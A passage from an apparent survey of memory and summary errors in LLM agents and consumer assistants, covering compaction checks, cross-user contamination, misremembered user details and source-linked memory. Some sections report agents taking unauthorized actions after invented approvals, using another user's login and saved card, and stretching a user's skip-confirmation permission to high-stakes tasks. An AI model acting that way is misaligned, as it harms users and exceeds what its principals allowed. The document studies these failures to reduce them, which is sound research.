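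Pruning is cheap because Jev's calls cost $1.19 to $1.52 per 1,000 tasks and the shorter summaries cut the agent's and summarizer's combined token use by 1 to 8 percent. The choice of judge matters more than the cost. When the summarizing model judged its own entries, results were worse than with no pruning in three of the four settings. It also changed its answer on 8.6 percent of entries when the question was repeated, compared with 2.1 percent for Jev.

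#### Sound inferences that the filter deletes

Having a source barely predicts whether a decision or to-do is correct. In the sample of 300, 92.2 percent of supported entries were correct, compared with 90.6 percent of unsupported ones. Most of the entries the filter removes are therefore correct. It also removes many entries that have a source, since Jev recognized only 64.2 percent of the supported entries in that sample.

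These deletions do little damage in the tests because the agent can still see the user's whole request and can usually work out a lost but correct to-do from it. On one task, however, the filter removed a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the request, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs.

The risk is greater in a long conversation. A rule such as "don't touch the billing module" comes from a user's message rather than a tool, so the filter as tested could delete it from a summary that had correctly kept it. Min and Chen acknowledge that earlier user messages would have to count as sources, but they have not tested a version that includes them.

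Deleting an entry also can't supply a fact the agent lacks. Chu replaced invented statements with neutral filler and reran the agent from the same point. For false approvals, this reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, although Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results. It made little difference for invented restrictions in summaries written after a rejected request, typically one about the wrong target. Agents still asked for confirmation in 190 of 236 runs, compared with 197 before the edit. When the replacement stated the true permission and named the allowed target, the number fell to 48.

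### Slipstream

Another way to check a summary is to compare it with what the agent does without it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent keep working from its full history while another model call writes the summary. The agent typically completes two to four steps in that time, and these are an independent check because the agent has not seen the summary.

A judge model then gives two scores from 0 to 10. One measures whether the agent's steps follow the plan in the summary, and the other whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on. If the average is at least 7, the agent switches to the summary and keeps the steps it has just completed. Otherwise, the system repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

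In one of their examples, an agent had to remove calls to a function from `a.py` and leave those in `b.py` alone. It had finished editing `a.py` when an ordinary compaction produced a summary with the instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. An agent with the full history would have moved on to testing. That conflicts with the summary's plan, so Slipstream's judge would have had a reason to reject the summary.

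Slipstream raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points on coding and web-research tasks with two open-weight models. Running the summary in parallel without the judge saved time but barely changed the success rate, so the gain came from the judge's checks. The judge rejected at most 8.5 percent of summaries, but a long run has many of them. At a 7 percent rejection rate, about half of runs with ten summaries would have at least one rejected.

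Omissions caused about 90 percent of the compaction failures that Chen and colleagues found, whereas most of the failures in the AppWorld study followed an unsupported entry. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) points out that AppWorld's apps keep their data, so an agent can often look up what a summary left out. An agent doing web research may never find the right candidate again if its summary drops it.

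The two methods should therefore catch different errors, though neither study compares them. Only Slipstream can restore missing information. But its judge checks only the next few steps, so it could easily pass an invented task that the agent would reach later, such as reporting a transaction at the end of a refund. It would also miss a misreading in the summary if the agent had already made the same mistake. If the agent had already been about to send Leslie every film, its next steps would have matched the summary.

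## One user's convention applied to another user's question

Some organizations run one agent for a whole team, and the agent reuses what it stored for one person when it works for another. An accurate entry can then cause an error, because the second person may mean something different by the same words. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination.

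### Three people count last year's patients

Their main example has three users asking one agent about a hospital database:

1. User A asks for the number of patients last year. The agent counts the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0.
2. User B asks the same question but adds that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange.
3. User C repeats A's question and also means the calendar year. The agent retrieves B's exchange, counts the past 12 months, and answers 2.

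The two counts would differ like this if, say, it is March and both patients arrived in January.

B's definition is right for B's question but wrong for C's. The agent kept the definition but not the fact that it applied only to B's request. Checking the entry against its source, as Zhang and Li's gate does, would not catch the error, because B really did define the phrase that way.

Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination by what the borrowed convention changes:

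- **Meaning (semantic).** One user wants microbiology cultures to count as lab tests. A later user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and gets a list that includes cultures.
- **Data transformation.** One user wants hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asks for a number and gets "nonzero" when the answer is 1.
- **Procedure.** One user wants each medical procedure counted once per patient. A later user who wants total occurrences gets a ranking based on patients.

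### With and without the earlier conversation

Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of shared state. The first was the memory of EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about hospital records and stores each question with the code and some background knowledge. They ran it on two public databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second was the message history in MURMUR, a simulated Slack workspace where the agent sees every user's full conversation history.

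The researchers wrote 34 conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent could solve without it. The agent then did each task with and without the earlier interaction in the shared state, which was otherwise identical. The convention contaminated 59.6 percent of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7 percent on eICU and 57.4 percent in Slack.

Ordinary use would probably produce much lower rates. Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks related to them. EHRAgent's memory held only five records and the agent retrieved four of them, so it was almost certain to see the convention. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an older model.

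Because the memory is small, the new record took the place of one of the four starting records that the agent saw in the clean runs. Some failures may therefore come from losing a good example rather than from the convention. Adding the same record without the convention would separate the two effects.

The experimenters reset EHRAgent's memory between trials, so the results don't show how far a convention would spread. In a deployed system, the agent might also store C's wrong answer, in an entry that includes code counting 12 months but doesn't mention B. To prevent this, Ding and colleagues propose that a write to shared state may keep or narrow an entry's scope but never silently widen it.

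### Cleaning entries before storage

Yang and colleagues also tested a write-time sanitizer, which cleans each interaction before it enters shared state. GPT-4o rewrites the interaction, keeping the task, facts and useful steps and removing personal definitions, formatting requests and working habits. If it can't separate what to keep from what to remove, it returns "NONE" and the system stores nothing.

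The table gives the contamination rate without and with the sanitizer. Each type had only three to seven conventions per setting, so the overall figures are more reliable than those for individual types.

| Setting | Meaning | Transformation | Procedure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
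| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

Even these results may overstate how well the sanitizer works. Its prompt lists many of the conventions in the test, including rounding, month-only dates, costs in thousands of dollars and "zero/nonzero". It also includes a warning that unwanted clauses often start with "For" or "Please", as many of the test clauses do. A convention that nobody had anticipated would be harder to recognize.

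Yang and colleagues don't report how often the sanitizer stored nothing or how much useful material it removed. A sanitizer that deleted everything would eliminate contamination, but the agent would learn nothing from earlier work.

### Code that keeps the convention

The sanitizer worked best in Slack because the shared state there is all conversation, and deleting the sentence that states a convention removes it. An EHRAgent record also contains code, which the sanitizer does not change.

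Suppose a user asks for the three most frequent procedures and wants each counted once per patient. The agent's code includes `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)`, which counts patients. The sanitizer deletes the once-per-patient request from the stored question but leaves that line in the code. When someone else asks for the three most frequent procedures, the stored question matches the new one almost word for word, and the agent reuses the code.

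Cleaning may even make such a record more misleading, because it removes the per-patient wording from the question but leaves code that counts per patient. With that wording, the agent at least had a chance to notice the difference.

In one published failure, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The stored code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. A later user who asked for the signed change got 26 instead of −1. The code also had a bug, because the first user's convention, applied correctly, would have given 1.

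A rounding rule is usually a single function call, so a program could search the code for it. A counting procedure can affect which tables the code joins and in what order, so there may be no single line to remove. Yang and colleagues suggest writing new code from the cleaned question instead of reusing the old code. They did not test this, and it would lose some of the benefit of storing solutions.

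### How often the failures were silent

On eICU, 98 percent of the failures without the sanitizer were wrong answers, and 2 percent were runs that gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, the split was 59 to 41 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complicated tables, where borrowed code is more likely to crash. A user who sees a crash knows that something went wrong, but user C has no reason to doubt an answer of 2.

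Users would notice some of the wrong answers, although the paper calls them all silent. Half of the eICU conventions were data transformations, such as giving a patient's age as "60s". Someone who needed the exact age would notice immediately.

### Newer models and other people's logins

No one appears to have rerun these tests on newer models. The closest later study, *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models in AppWorld, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Its entries were login details, which, like the conventions, are right for one user and wrong for another.

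A shared store of 763 logins from 99 users returned another user's login for 84.7 percent of the apps that a task required. Agents rarely used these logins when they saw the five best-matching notes in their original wording. DeepSeek's model used one in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions and in 3 of 60 when they stated facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 used one in 0 of 30 runs when the notes stated facts about the current user. In the earlier formula, *r* was high in these runs, but *a* was close to zero.

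Use of other people's logins rose when So and colleagues reworded the same notes as the user's own saved logins. DeepSeek then used another person's login in 8 of 60 runs with five notes, and in 34 to 36 of 60 with only the top note. In a separate test, they replaced the user's login for one app with another person's, again worded as the user's record. Each of the seven models then used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. When both logins were present, DeepSeek used the wrong one in one run and Sonnet in none.

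User C's position is closer to the harmful case because C has probably never told the agent what "last year" means, so B's definition may be the only one in memory. Unlike many usernames, a date range also gives no hint of whose it is.

Naming the owner in the sentence that contained the login, as in "Earlier session for Norman", cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. With an owner tag at the end of each line instead, Sonnet still misused the login in 28 of 35 runs, compared with 3 when the line began with an owner field. Even with the sentence wording, DeepSeek misused the login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19 when every line wrongly named the current user as the owner. The software should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated session instead of asking a model to infer it.

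Ordinary tests can miss this kind of error. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one of them, it bought the requested earbuds with that person's saved card.

### Storing who, which project and until when

The system could keep B's convention and record that it applies only to user B's work on the admissions report, until the report is finished. *TRACE* (2026) describes records with a task and role, a period of validity and a link to the source. The period has to be separate from the link because a genuine booking confirmation still has a source after somebody cancels the booking.

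The software can then check these limits before it ranks records by similarity, as *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes, so B's record would never enter the context window when C asks a question. The check also keeps B's code away from C, wherever in the code the convention appears.

Relying on the model to follow the limits is less reliable. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents other users' preferences, marked with their source, and told the agents not to treat them as the current user's. Agents had still wrongly applied one of these preferences in about 3.4 percent of the failed tasks where they had seen them. For the worst model on coding tasks, the figure was 10.7 percent.

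Models are also poor at recording the limits of a user's request. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) examined 599 notes that agents had written about a single user's requests to skip confirmation, and found that 93 percent were broader than the request. Giving the agents the original transcript instead of the notes preserved the limits, but the agents still applied the permission to unrelated, high-stakes tasks.

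Access rules designed for privacy would not keep B's definition from C, since it isn't secret. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, therefore treat usefulness and privacy as separate limits. For an entry *e*, they require

Aud(*e*) ⊆ *G*(*e*) ∩ *D*(*e*),

where Aud(*e*) is the set of permitted readers, *G*(*e*) the readers for whom the entry is valid, and *D*(*e*) those who may see it without exposing anything private. (A reader here is a user working with a particular agent.) B's definition could be in *D* for everyone, but it is in *G* only for B, so only B's agents should read it.

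MIXUA uses a model to assign each lesson to one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. It has no level for a team, so if the whole finance department uses "last year" to mean the past 12 months, the system must either learn this from each member separately or apply it to the entire company.

Members of a group often use the same word to mean different things. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "token", which means a piece of text to some engineers and a login credential to others. The best memory system correctly answered 37.7 percent of the questions whose wording depended on the asker's role. These questions were deliberately hard, since the benchmark kept only those that a simpler search system had answered wrongly.

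### What separate memories would cost

Giving every user a separate memory would prevent this contamination, but the agent could no longer use what it learned from one user's work to help another. Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off with five simulated users and seven agents. Each user stated their document formatting preferences only in the first round.

| Memory | Gain in task success over no memory | Preferences followed later |
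|---|---|---|
| Separate for each user and agent | 4.3 points | 80% |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 points | 11% |
| One store for everyone, with users' private material | 13.2 points | 15% |
| MIXUA's four levels (four versions) | 12.8 to 16.3 points | 80 to 90% |

Keeping memories separate lost more than half of the gain available from a common store. The four levels clearly helped the agents follow preferences, but they improved task success by at most about three points over the better common store. Most tasks in the later rounds were repeats, which made other users' notes more useful than they would normally be.

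Hu and colleagues found that sharing memory between users helps less when a user already has more relevant experience. On web tasks with one of their models, sharing raised the percentage of correct steps by 4.1 points when users had no earlier experience with the website. The gain was 1.3 points when users had experience with the site for about half of the tasks, and there was no gain when they had experience for nearly all of them. New users would therefore lose the most if memories were kept separate.

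Their system, ShareMem, shares procedures but keeps each person's preferences separate. A shared entry specifies which preference the agent should look up, and the agent gets the value from the current user's memory. For the hospital question, the shared entry would have the agent check what the user means by "last year" before counting, and B's definition, "past 12 months", would stay in B's memory. If C's memory contains no definition, the agent still has to ask C or use the calendar year. With all four models, ShareMem scored higher on average than separate memories on web, service and coding tasks, although some gains were small.

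## Consumer assistants that misremember their users

A personal assistant such as ChatGPT usually serves one person, so it rarely confuses one user's conventions with another's. But people ask about their children, shop for their friends and invent characters, and the assistant has to work out which details describe the user. A wrong guess can affect later conversations on other subjects.

### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude remember

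All three products store details that users ask them to remember, along with others that the software selects by itself.

ChatGPT keeps a summary of the user and continually updates it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It can draw on past chats, uploaded files, the user's own instructions and connected apps such as Gmail. It can also use saved memories, separate items that the user or ChatGPT chose to keep. Users can read and correct the summary, but it leaves out some of what ChatGPT may use. A list of sources may appear below a personalized answer, but it can also be incomplete.

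Gemini saves instructions at the user's request and derives "personalised insights" from past chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Eligible users can view and edit a memory summary, or ask "What do you know about me?" If they connect other Google services, a feature called Personal Intelligence also searches their email, photos, and YouTube and search histories while Gemini prepares an answer. A wrong inference from this search may appear only in that answer and never become a stored entry.

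Claude saves short topics during a conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each project has its own memory, and by default Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats.

Memory saves users from repeating themselves and can prevent mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy, which Claude can consider in meal plans once the user allows it to store sensitive topics. Gemini can suggest restaurants near a traveler's hotel without asking where the hotel is. Corrections also carry over, so if a user replaces a company's old name in one of Claude's topics, later conversations use the new one.

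### How an assistant gets the wrong idea

An assistant may mistake another person's tastes for the user's. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists this among the known faults of Google's feature. A receipt for heavy metal tickets might lead Gemini to suggest more concerts, even if the user bought the tickets for a brother's birthday. Google gave a similar example at launch. Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user is only there because their son plays.

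A single request can also turn into a lasting preference. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of real ChatGPT memories, describes a user who wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", which ChatGPT stored as "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else. Such an entry may be hard to dislodge, since planted preferences persisted on every model in Wang's tests.

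Stored memories can also omit that a detail is fictional. Another user in that study asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to "something more interesting". The name is redacted, but the request reads like an instruction about a character. The stored memory gives the new job, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, without mentioning a story. The memory of a joke about another user's appearance kept more of the context, recording that the user "describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas". Without the word "describes", ChatGPT might later take the comparison literally.

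Old facts cause errors when the assistant never learns that they have changed. Venkatachary's examples include an anniversary dinner for a couple who have separated, and a recommendation for the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. Even an explicit correction can fail, as when a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Venkatachary does not say how often these errors happen.

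### A child's allergy in three later answers

Suppose a parent asks, "What can I pack for a school trip? No peanuts, because of an allergy." The allergy is the daughter's, but the assistant stores "User is allergic to peanuts." Three later requests could then go wrong in different ways:

1. The parent wants a restaurant for a dinner without the children. The assistant leaves out a Thai place that the parent would have liked. It doesn't mention peanuts, so the parent never finds out why.
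2. The parent asks for snacks for the daughter's hike. As far as the memory shows, the daughter has no allergy, and the assistant suggests peanut butter crackers. The parent would probably catch this, but a babysitter who receives the list might not.
3. The parent asks for help with a medical form, and the assistant enters a peanut allergy. If the parent signs without noticing, the error moves into a doctor's records, where editing the assistant's memory can't reach it.

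Storing "User's daughter is allergic to peanuts" would have prevented all three errors. Storing no health information would also prevent the false entry, but the assistant would then have no record of real allergies. Claude offers a compromise, an optional setting that lets it save sensitive topics and shows a notice each time it does, so the parent could correct the entry immediately.

### Memories from 80 ChatGPT users

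The best evidence from a deployed product comes from Dash and colleagues. They recruited 80 people who had obtained their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories for 65 of them. Only 4 percent of these memories came after a request that contained a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". The phrase search may have missed some requests, but ChatGPT clearly chose most of the memories itself.

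The researchers then had GPT-4o judge how well each memory followed from the user's messages and earlier memories.

| Support for the memory | Share |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weak | 5% |
| None, or contradicted | 4% |

The last two rows total about 185 memories, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some of these were probably correct, because ChatGPT could have taken them from uploaded files that the judge didn't see. But a well-supported memory can also be false, for example if the user's circumstances have since changed.

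The paper's more flattering headline figure is that 84 percent of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, but the 84 percent is actually the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. Word overlap is a poor test of accuracy. For example, "User is allergic to peanuts" would share most of its words with a conversation about the daughter's allergy.

Just over half of the memories described something psychological, and 73 percent of those recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences and goals. A one-off desire is easiest to mistake for a lasting one in these entries. Although OpenAI's policy was not to store health details unless the user asked, 35 percent of participants had at least one health-related memory.

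The study does not show how often a wrong memory changed an answer. It covers only the older list of saved memories, so the accuracy of ChatGPT's current summary is unknown. Public evidence on Gemini is even more limited. Popular Science's *How to get Gemini to remember (or forget) everything you’ve said* reports that Gemini's memory worked "rather well" in testing but sometimes picked out the wrong details.

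### False memories in simulated conversations

Researchers can count errors more precisely in laboratory studies because they know what the memory should contain. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 users whose jobs, health and tastes changed over the years, in about 30,000 rounds of dialogue. It tested memory software sold to developers, so its error rates do not describe ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

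In some conversations, the simulated assistant mentioned a false detail that the user did not confirm. In one example, the assistant recalled that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replied by thanking "Linda and Joseph", but the software stored Mark, the false name from the assistant's message.

| System | False details ignored | Changes recorded correctly | Questions answered correctly |
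|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 57% | 26% | 53% |
| Memobase | 81% | 5% | 35% |
| MemOS | 45% | 62% | 67% |
| Supermemory | 52% | 16% | 54% |
| Zep | not measured | 47% | 55% |

Memobase ignored the most false details largely because it stored so little. It captured only 15 percent of the facts it was supposed to keep, compared with 74 percent for MemOS. Storing more lets a system answer more questions, but it also lets in more errors. (MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, helped create the benchmark, so the ranking deserves some caution.)

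When a fact changed, the systems usually recorded nothing and left the old fact in place, and seldom recorded the wrong change. In one example, a user reports that their health has worsened to "Poor", but the memory still lists it as "Good".

Mem0 also stored many unnecessary entries. Overall, 61 percent of its entries were accurate, compared with 86 percent of those that matched a fact on the benchmark's list. The published figures imply that only about 14 percent of the other entries were accurate. A stricter rule about what to store might remove many errors while losing little useful information, although Chen and colleagues did not test one.

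### Accurate memories in the wrong answers

Correct memories can also make an answer worse. Google calls one version of this "tunnel vision", for example when Gemini plans a whole trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, use a stored preference only when it suits the situation. Each of the 1,227 test pairs presented the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which suited the preference. The situations differed in details such as who the advice was for or how much money was available. The models relied on the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of pairs, and gave suitable answers in both in only 4 to 18 percent.

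Some of these failures are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee at another shop later. The advice counted as a failure, though a user that particular might have welcomed it. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that gave one option for each situation, which some users would find helpful. The models did better when choosing from four prepared replies, getting both situations right in 24 to 66 percent of pairs, so they can often recognize a suitable answer that they would not write themselves.

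*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that certain stored memories should not have influenced. An irrelevant memory distorted the median model's answer in 53 percent of cases, and the median model followed a user's stored beliefs in 97 percent of the cases designed to test that. A search program had looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The benchmark also has 100 questions where memory helps, so a model can't score well just by ignoring its memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the harmful cases, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories.

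The memory software can also make an assistant better at recalling past conversations but more likely to bring up personal details unnecessarily. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems using older models. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS answered 78 percent of questions about past conversations correctly, while a simple search of the history answered 49 percent. But on questions unrelated to the user, where 100 means no unnecessary personal references, MemOS scored 43 and simple search 78. The model without memory scored almost 100 because it had no personal information to mention.

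Part of the problem was that the software nearly always returned the closest entries it could find, even when a question had no connection to the user's history, and the model tended to use them. Returning nothing when no entry is close enough would help with unrelated questions. It would do less to keep the coffee shops out of the travel plan, because a liking for coffee is somewhat relevant to travel.

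### What users notice and what deletion removes

Users can correct only the errors they notice. They can easily spot an unwanted remark about golf but overlook a restaurant left out of an answer. ChatGPT's list of sources may show the memory behind an answer, and Gemini lets users regenerate an answer without personalization and compare the two. None of these studies measured how often people catch a false memory in normal use.

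Once they do, deleting the entry may not be enough, because the same information can survive elsewhere.

| Product | Deleting a chat | What else to remove |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Leaves any separate saved memory in place | The saved memory, the summary, and any files or connected apps with the same information |
| Gemini | Stops personalization based on that chat | Access to any connected app that contains the information |
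| Claude | Leaves memories made from the chat in place | Each related memory |

OpenAI lists saved memories and the summary as separate places to clear, so deleting a saved memory may leave a sentence derived from it in the summary. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. Google warns that changes to an email or photo may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

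Claude's older memory was a summary that the software updated daily from the user's chats, so the contents of a deleted chat disappeared from it within 24 hours. The new version updates during the conversation, which makes corrections faster. However, deleting a chat no longer removes the memory entries that came from it, and a user could easily overlook them.

For the parent in the allergy example, correcting the entry is probably safer than deleting it. The parent didn't say whose allergy it was in the original question, so if that chat is still available, the assistant could draw the same wrong conclusion again. A correction such as "My daughter has the allergy, not me" gives the assistant the missing fact.

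A false memory can also spread to another product. Google's *Make the switch* describes how users can ask their current assistant for a summary of what it knows about them and paste it into Gemini. Claude has a similar import feature. If the summary includes the wrong allergy, the parent has to correct it in both places.

### The right to correct an inference

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and Google's privacy notice applies this right to personal data in Gemini's responses. Users can submit a request through the help center or report a legal issue from the response itself.

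The right probably covers many inferences as well as facts that users typed in. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. "User is allergic to peanuts" is information about an identifiable person even if the assistant made it up, so the parent should be able to have it corrected.

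But the court also said in the same judgment that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and that exam candidates can't use the right to correction to change their wrong answers afterward, because the script is supposed to show what they knew that day. Similarly, a chat log accurately records that the parent asked about peanuts, so the parent may have no right to change it, even if the assistant could misread it again.

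Other inferences are harder to call inaccurate. One memory in the ChatGPT study was that a user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT", and the user and the company might reasonably disagree about "heavily". Gemini's inferences from connected apps can be hard to correct. If Gemini concludes from a photo album that someone loves golf, the photos are genuine and there may be no stored statement to change. The user can object to the answer, but Gemini may draw the same conclusion the next time it searches the album.

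## Linking each memory to the evidence behind it

Anyone checking a stored entry such as "User is allergic to peanuts" has to ask the user again or go back to the conversation it came from. Most memory software stores the conclusion without a link to its source, so an agent that reads the entry can only trust it or ignore it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built WikiTrace, a memory that links every stored lesson to the run it came from, and tested whether agents make fewer mistakes when they can open that run.

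### Why agents with memory fail tasks they can solve

Lee and colleagues began with tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. They found 355 such failures across five kinds of memory, including their own. They used a language model to compare each failed run with a successful run of the same task, find the first turn where the two diverged in a way that led to the failure, and judge the cause.

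| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 |
| The memory was sound but did not apply to this task | 41 |
| The memory was sound but the agent misread or stretched it | 45 |
| The memory was sound but another one fitted the task better | 28 |
| No link to any memory | 171 |

The agent had followed a memory in 184 of the failures (52 percent), but the memory was wrong in only 70 (20 percent of all failures). Most of those 184 failures would therefore have remained even if every false memory had been removed.

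In one case, the user's friend Ronald texted to ask for an Amazon order and a payment request on Venmo. The agent did both. It also had a memory about replying to contacts who text to ask for information, so it sent Ronald a confirmation that nobody wanted. The extra message made it fail the task.

Agents vary from one attempt to the next, which may explain some of the 171 failures without a link. When rerun without memory, the agent failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it usually solved. The judge also attributed a failure to a memory only if the agent referred to the memory or visibly followed it, so failures caused by a subtler influence would be counted in the last row.

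### A lamp rule contradicted by its own run

One of the wrong memories came from ExpeL, an earlier method that keeps a list of rules and revises it while reading successful runs. The memory was a rule for household tasks in ALFWorld where the agent has to look at an object under a lamp. According to the rule, the task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp, "either on the surface or in your hand", but the agent actually has to be holding the object.

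ExpeL added the quoted words while reading a batch of runs that included this one, about a pencil:

1. By turn 4, the lamp is on and the pencil is lying on the desk beside it. If the rule were right, the task would end here.
2. The task continues through turn 7.
3. At turn 8, the agent picks up the pencil, and the task ends.

The run's only label was "success", which does not identify the action that achieved it, so ExpeL had to guess the action even though the log showed it. Later, an agent with this rule had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. It turned on the lamp beside the vase and declared the task finished, but it had failed. The same agent solved the task when it ran without memory.

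In a case like this, the agent could have caught the mistake by reading five turns of the pencil run, but ExpeL had not kept a link to that run.

### How WikiTrace stores its links and when agents follow them

WikiTrace keeps three layers of read-only text files:

- **Raw runs** contain the task, the outcome and every turn's reasoning, action and result, unchanged.
- **Compilations** are a model's explanations of why each run succeeded or failed, with the observation behind each point.
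- **Insights** are short lessons. Each gives an instruction, the conditions for using it, the number of its source run and whether that run succeeded.

In WikiTrace, a model writes one compilation and up to three insights per run, in a single call. WikiTrace never merges or revises insights, which avoids the damage from repeated rewriting and gives each insight exactly one source. However, the memory can contain duplicates and contradictions, which the agent has to sort out.

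At the start of a task, the agent receives every insight (141 of them in one ALFWorld example) and a list of the three most similar past runs. Under its instructions, it should open an insight's source if the insight lacks a detail it needs, came from a failed run or conflicts with another insight. It should check for these conditions before its first action and again whenever an action fails. The instructions are stricter for customer-service tasks and tasks in everyday apps, where the agent should, before starting, check the source of every insight it plans to rely on. The agent can list a run's actions, one per line, and then read only the relevant turns.

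The instructions also warn that the explanation of a failed run is a guess and that "Only the raw turns are certain." The agent is not allowed to replay an old run, because that run started from a different situation.

In PlanCraft, a test based on crafting items in Minecraft, an insight from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another insight recommended. The WikiTrace agent opened the record of a successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and used it. An agent with the same insights but no links to the runs behind them relied on the wrong insight and failed.

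### What the links added

The main experiment used eight test sets covering household chores, science experiments, crafting, everyday apps and retail customer service. Every method used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and built its memory from the same 38 to 54 practice runs per benchmark. AWM stores workflows from successful runs, and ReasoningBank stores strategies from successes and failures.

| Memory | Average score |
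|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 |
| AWM | 81.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 |
| WikiTrace's insights without links | 87.0 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 |

WikiTrace scored highest on all eight sets. However, the insights alone accounted for 7.5 points of its 10.7-point lead over using no memory, and the links and the instructions to use them added the other 3.2. About half of those 3.2 points came from the two PlanCraft sets, where scores also varied most between trials. With a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, the links added 1.8 points on three of the sets.

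The older methods may have been at a slight disadvantage. ExpeL, for example, normally compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, but here it had only one attempt at each. These methods still did worse when they were allowed to read the practice runs three or nine times. WikiTrace cost 17 percent more per task than the insights without links.

The links also reduced the harm from memory. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 4.5 percent of the time with WikiTrace and 6.5 percent with the unlinked insights. When rerun without memory, it failed 9.7 percent of the time, so even the unlinked insights prevented more of these failures than they caused. In the failure analysis, failures from wrong or inapplicable memories fell from 26 without links to 13 with WikiTrace. Failures from misreading a sound memory rose from 2 to 6, but these counts are too small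 to establish a trend.

It is less clear how much of this came from reading the evidence. In the three text simulations, agents opened a source in only about 27 percent of runs. Runs in which they opened nothing still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than runs with unlinked insights, depending on the group of tasks. Agents that opened nothing also reported using 19 to 28 percent fewer insights. They may have been more selective because they were told to check, because a note beside each insight showed whether the run it came from had succeeded, or both. The unlinked version had no such note. Testing a version with the note and a warning, but no sources to open, would show how much the evidence contributes.

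Opening a source seems to help most when the agent has a definite question. WikiTrace led the unlinked version by 10.4 points when the agent looked something up after a failed action or because it doubted an insight, and by 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent looked for one specific fact after a failed action. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the agents chose when to look and a language model inferred their reasons.

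### Claims that lose the limits of their source

A memory can be true and still not justify an action. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority collapse" for memory consolidation that keeps a claim but drops the source's limits on how the claim can be used.

In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent about the cancellation policy. In the first version, the customer adds, "My home city is Asterhaven." In the second, the customer never mentions a city, but the policy lookup returns a third-party report that the customer lives in Asterhaven. The memory software may store "The user's home city is Asterhaven" in both cases. If a later request depends on the home city, the agent can use what the customer said, but it should ask before acting on the third-party report, even if the report is correct.

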